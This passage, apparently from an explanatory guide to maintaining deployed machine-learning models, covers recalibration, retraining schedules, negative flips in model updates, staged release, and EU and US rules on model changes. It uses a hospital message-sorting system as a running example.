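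Small corrections also need less data. Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026), in *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, used a 2015 survey of US school students to fit a score that estimated which students had reported a suicide attempt in the past year, then applied it to four later surveys. Its AUROC stayed between 0.852 and 0.860, but it overestimated the average risk in three of the four. With 250 new labels, refitting the whole score lowered the AUROC by about 0.04, and changing only *b* did better in all 50 repetitions. About one student in ten reported an attempt, so 250 labels contain only about 25 attempts, very few for re-estimating the effects of 14 predictors. Even the simple correction needed 2,000 labels to meet the researchers' calibration standard in at least 92% of repetitions.

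**Reweighting** can correct predictions after a label shift. In the earlier flu example, where flu rose from 5% to 30% of patients, the operator multiplies the odds of flu for a patient with a fever by (0.30/0.05)/(0.70/0.95), or 8.1. The prediction rises from 30% to the correct 77% without retraining. For a covariate shift, the operator can retrain on old labelled cases, counting each case several times if its kind has become more common.

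**Handing uncertain cases to people** doesn't change the model's predictions, but some of the cases handed over will be ones it would have got right. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) sets the threshold for declining to answer by counting how many correct answers the model would lose on held-out cases. The hospital could do the same and then check that its reviewers can handle the number of messages they would receive.

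### When retraining helps

In *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model*, Williams, Sinha and colleagues (2026) simulated five years of using a model at Perth Children's Hospital to estimate each emergency patient's chance of admission. Adding up these chances gave an estimate of the beds needed that day. The hospital admitted about 38 of these patients a day on average.

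| Retraining | AUROC | Average error in beds a day |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 0.843 | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 0.844 | 2.73 |
| Every three months | 0.842 | 3.69 |
| Yearly | 0.837 | 4.08 |
| Every two years | 0.831 | 3.94 |
| Never | 0.822 | 7.69 |

By 2024, the model that was never retrained was off by 10.6 beds a day, compared with 1.8 for the model retrained weekly. Even so, a hospital that watched only the AUROC would have seen little reason to retrain. The difference between weekly and monthly retraining was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the two are equally good. One retraining took about five minutes on four GPUs, so a monthly schedule would mainly reduce the work of checking new versions.

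*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared retraining on a fixed schedule with retraining triggered by two alarms in 3,933 simulated runs. One alarm went off when the recent error rate passed a threshold, and the other used ADWIN. Each policy could retrain only a limited number of times. The table shows accuracy on artificial data after the right answers began to change.

| Policy | Sudden change | Gradual change | Change that keeps reversing |
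|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed schedule | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Retraining on a schedule did best except when the change kept reversing, and its worse result there could have been chance. ADWIN often missed gradual changes. The error threshold used up most of its retrainings before anything had changed, but this reflects its setting as much as it reflects alarms in general. Dasari set the threshold at a 27% error rate over the latest 200 cases, when the normal rate was 23.8%. An error rate measured over 200 cases has a standard error of three percentage points, so ordinary variation would often push it past the threshold. A CUSUM rule with a suitable alarm level might have done better.

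In Dasari's experiments, none of these retraining policies was needed when the model adjusted its weights slightly after every case. It reached about 77% on the artificial data with or without retraining. But it was a simple linear model that received each correct answer immediately. A bank couldn't do this with Dasari's loan data, because it can't know right away whether a borrower will default.

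Some evidence supports monitoring a deployed model and choosing a repair when an alarm goes off. *Comparison of Methods for Incorporating Related Data When Developing Clinical Prediction Models* describes work by Davis and colleagues on a model that predicts kidney injury after a heart procedure. Over six years, their monitoring led to one retraining and two recalibrations. The updated model was better calibrated than the original, which overestimated the risk.

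Rahman and Tabassum's policy also led to one retraining and two recalibrations over nine years of loans. They set the cost of a retraining at 5 units and a recalibration at 1, and reported a total of 12 for this policy and 45 for yearly retraining. The three repairs add up to only 7, so the total probably includes the initial training. The policy had a lower average AUROC than yearly retraining, and the totals leave out what the extra errors would cost the bank.

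### Updates that break old answers

A new version can be more accurate on average and still get cases wrong that the old one got right, which researchers call negative flips. If an update repairs 35 of the hospital's 1,000 test messages and breaks 20, accuracy rises from 92.5% to 94%, but staff at the desks may mostly notice the 20 new mistakes.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, counted negative flips in published language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. These are some of their results:

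| Update | Test | Change in accuracy | Right answers that became wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | School maths | +3.1 points | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
| Qwen2.5 to Qwen3 | Multiple-choice questions | +2.1 points | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Short programs | +2.2 points | 26 of 257 (10.1%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Harder maths | +23.6 points | 228 of 1,139 (20.0%) |

On the multiple-choice questions, the Qwen update made 365 right answers wrong and about 430 wrong answers right, so nearly 800 answers changed even though the overall gain was small. Some of the old right answers were probably lucky guesses, because the models had to answer without reasoning and the old one got only 42% right. Larger models may also lose fewer right answers. Guessing is a less likely explanation for the programming and maths results, since a model rarely guesses a working program.

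*MUSCLE* (2024) found more negative flips when the overall gain was small, though the last row of the table shows that a large gain does not prevent them. According to *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025), negative flips are most likely when an update adds new categories. If the hospital added a new category by making the wound nurse a fifth desk, some messages about rashes or stitches that used to reach the right desk might go to the nurse instead.

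An operator could keep the old model running and send it the cases that the new one seems likely to break. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10% of cases in three combinations of update and test. The method caught between 27% and 31% of the negative flips, which are cases the old model got right and the new one got wrong, but it also lost some of the new model's correct answers. Accuracy rose in only one combination, by 1.8 points, or about three of 164 programming problems. Testing each update on a list of cases that must not break is simpler, and the hospital can start that list with messages about chest pain.

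### How often to retrain

*Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (2026) objects to fixed schedules because they can retrain too early, which wastes computing and staff time, or too late, which lets errors build up. A simple calculation balances these costs. Suppose an update costs *c*, and the daily loss from errors starts at zero after each update and grows by *a* each day. Over *T* days the loss adds up to *aT*²/2, so the average cost per day is

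cost per day = *c*/*T* + *aT*/2

A longer interval lowers the first term and raises the second. The total is lowest where they are equal:

*T* = √(2*c*/*a*)

If the hospital pays $8,000 for each update and the daily loss grows by $10 a day, updating every √(16,000/10) = 40 days costs the least. The loss would grow at this rate if, for example, accuracy on 10,000 daily messages fell by 0.02 percentage points a day, adding two misdirected messages to the daily total each day, and each one cost $5 to correct.

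| Interval | Updates, per day | Errors, per day | Total per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | $400 | $100 | $500 |
| 40 days | $200 | $200 | $400 |
| 80 days | $100 | $400 | $500 |
| 365 days | $22 | $1,825 | $1,847 |

Halving or doubling the best interval raises the total by only a quarter, so rough estimates of *c* and *a* are good enough. The best interval also depends on load. At the hospital's present 1,000 messages a day, the same fall in accuracy adds a tenth as much to the total, and the best interval is 126 days.

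The formula rests on several assumptions:

- **Losses grow steadily.** After a sudden change, such as the arrival of the wound nurse, the hospital should act at once. If the change costs an extra $1,000 a day, an $8,000 update pays for itself in eight days.
- **Each update removes the whole loss.** If a new version is already ten days out of date when it goes live, the average cost rises by $100 a day, although the best interval stays at 40 days.
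- **Updates have a fixed cost and break nothing.** Testing for negative flips belongs in *c*, and so does the harm from those that the tests miss.
- **Every error has a price.** Few people would put a price on a delayed message about chest pain, so the hospital also needs a minimum accuracy that triggers a repair whatever the schedule.

Regol, Schwinn and colleagues (2025), in *When to retrain a machine learning model*, drop the assumption of steady growth. They divide the cost of retraining by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. For the hospital, with a period of one day, this is $8,000/(10,000 × $5), or 0.16, so retraining pays for itself if it lowers the error rate by, for example, 0.8 percentage points for 20 days. Their method forecasts the accuracy of the present model and possible replacements, and retrains only if the expected gain is large enough. It beat existing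 methods on seven data sets. Methods that relied on drift alarms retrained far too often when retraining was expensive, because the alarms don't factor in its cost.

### Whether to keep or extend the system

A repaired model may no longer be worth running. GAO's accountability framework, *Artificial Intelligence* (2021), covers whether to keep using a model in practices 4.4 and 4.5. GAO drew the framework from published work, interviews and a forum of 23 experts, and wrote it for auditors and the organisations they examine.

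In **Practice 4.4**, GAO advises organisations to check whether the system is still useful. One forum participant gave the example of a model trained on 2019 traffic, which might have been useless in 2020 because the pandemic had emptied the roads. GAO advises organisations to compare the system with its alternatives as laws, budgets and risks change, and to decide in advance which measurements would lead them to retire it and how they would do so. The hospital's sorter could become useless without losing any accuracy, for example if a new web form let patients choose the right desk themselves. Retiring it would then mean moving its messages to the form, keeping any records that may be needed for complaints, and making sure no other software still depends on its output.

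In **Practice 4.5**, the organisation identifies the conditions, if any, in which it may expand the system. GAO warns that success in one region may not carry over to another, and that health systems differ in their patients and data. An auditor would ask to see the tests that identified the conditions and check whether managers used them in their decision.

GAO states that its framework does not specify acceptable levels of performance, so an organisation could answer every question and still set a very low standard. GAO's reason is that the right level depends on the use, and a single level for traffic forecasts and patient messages would indeed make little sense. But leaving the level open is defensible only if the organisation writes down its own levels before it sees the results, so that an auditor can check whether it kept to them.

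### Releasing in stages

A staged release limits the harm from a wrong decision to extend.

| Stage | What happens | What it can reveal | Evidence needed to continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial without effect | The model sorts a clinic's messages, but staff do not see its choices | Accuracy and speed on real messages | The model passes at that clinic, and the trial includes several Monday mornings |
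| Small release | One clinic acts on the model's choices | How staff respond, and how much work reviewers get | Errors and queues stay within their limits for several weeks |
| Wider release | The volume roughly doubles at each step | Faults that appear only at higher load or in new combinations | The same limits hold at each volume |

A trial in which the model's choices have no effect keeps the model from influencing the labels. However, it cannot show how clerks will respond to those choices, so a small release has to follow even a perfect trial.

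A small release can pass without a serious error even if the model would make many at full volume. If 300 messages pass without one, the true rate could still be as high as about 1% (3/300, the upper limit at 95% confidence). At 10,000 messages a day, that would mean 100 serious errors daily. The hospital should therefore keep the old procedure ready at every stage and agree beforehand which results would make it return to the previous stage.

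### Who answers for a new use in the EU

The EU's AI Act places most duties on a system's provider, which develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer, such as a hospital that uses the system, has fewer. The distinction depends partly on the system's intended purpose, which is the use and conditions of use that the provider specifies in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

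The 2024 text of the EU AI Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment, and that either affects compliance with the rules for high-risk systems or alters the system's intended purpose. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, explains that a deployer takes on a provider's obligations if it substantially modifies another company's system, sells it under its own name or starts using it for a high-risk purpose. Annex III lists triage of emergency patients as a high-risk use. A hospital that bought software to sort billing questions, and then used it to decide who needs urgent care, might therefore take on a provider's obligations.

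Providers of high-risk systems must also carry out post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing performance data throughout a system's life under a written plan. Deployers must monitor the system according to the provider's instructions and report serious problems.

These rules do not apply yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the dates after Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 changed them:

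| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Most of the Act |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for the high-risk uses in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in regulated products covered by Annex I |

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are largely cosmetic and only delay the requirements. Officials reply that providers needed more time, partly because the technical standards were late. European standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management. A delay helps providers that have no standard to follow, but it doesn't address Raposo's objection that the Act demands too much.

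Others may object that the definition of substantial modification discourages repairs, because a hospital could leave an ageing model alone rather than risk a new assessment. The 2024 text partly addresses this by exempting changes to systems that continue to learn, if the provider planned and documented those changes in its original assessment. The exemption protects routine retraining more than new uses.

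### Planned changes under US rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates AI that counts as a medical device. US law generally excludes hospital administrative software from this category, but software that ranks patients by how urgently they need care might not be excluded.

Makers of AI devices can ask the FDA to approve future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) recommends that a plan contain three parts: the changes the maker intends, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their effects. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the maker can then make the changes without a new submission for each one. The FDA issued the current version of the guidance in August 2025. The first final version dates from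 December 2024, according to *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*, a summary by the law firm Foley.

A plan for the message sorter might allow retraining every 40 days on new messages from the same clinics, with a fixed test and pass mark for each version. It would not normally cover a change of intended use, such as drafting medical replies.

Under these plans, the maker tests each new version itself, and the FDA does not review the results before patients depend on that version. The FDA has already reviewed the test, so the maker cannot choose an easier one after a bad result. However, this protection depends on how good the test is, and patients may have changed since the FDA approved it. Nobody can plan for every useful change, but a fresh review is most valuable for the changes nobody foresaw. The plans also fit poorly with a rented language model whose provider can replace it without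 notice, unless the device maker's contract fixes the version.

### The hospital's decision

The hospital writes down three criteria before it begins.

| Test | Pass | Expected result for the full plan |
|---|---|---|
| Load | At least 99% of messages sorted within a minute during a three-hour Monday peak | Fails with one server |
| New message types | At least 918 of 1,000 random messages correct at each clinic, and no more urgent messages missed than clerks miss | Depends on the clinic |
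| Reviewer capacity | No more than 25 flagged messages a day per reviewer, and none left overnight | Fails with two reviewers |

With one server, patients wait up to 40 minutes on a Monday. If a second server is added and messages are split evenly at random, each server receives 440 messages an hour and can sort 720. The simple queueing formula gives a mean time of 13 seconds per message, with 0.9% of messages taking more than a minute. This passes only narrowly on paper, so the hospital has to confirm it with a load test. If either server fails during the peak, the long wait returns.

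**New message types.** The pass mark is 918 rather than 900 so that the whole 95% interval lies above the 90% the hospital requires. A clinic where a tenth of messages are unusual should score about 92.5%, so it can enter a trial in which the model's output has no effect. A clinic where half are unusual is forecast to score 82.5%, with an interval of 78% to 87%, which is entirely below 90%. That clinic has to wait for a retrained model, which would need to sort about 89% of unusual messages correctly, up from 70%. The new version must also pass the test for broken answers at the main hospital.

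Having people check all of that clinic's unusual messages would not solve the problem. If it sends 1,000 messages a day, 500 would need checking, which is work for 20 reviewers. The hospital excludes the children's clinic entirely until it has labelled messages from parents and tested the model on them.

The two current reviewers can handle the 50 messages that the model flags each day. If the first new clinic adds 500 messages a day and the model still flags one in twenty, the hospital will need a third reviewer before the small release begins. If the model flags one in ten of the clinic's messages, the hospital will need a fourth as well.

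The hospital can start with one clinic, two servers and an extra reviewer, but it cannot yet approve the full plan. At 10,000 messages a day, it would need 20 reviewers. If it can employ only six, the expansion has to stop at about 3,000 messages a day, however many servers it buys.
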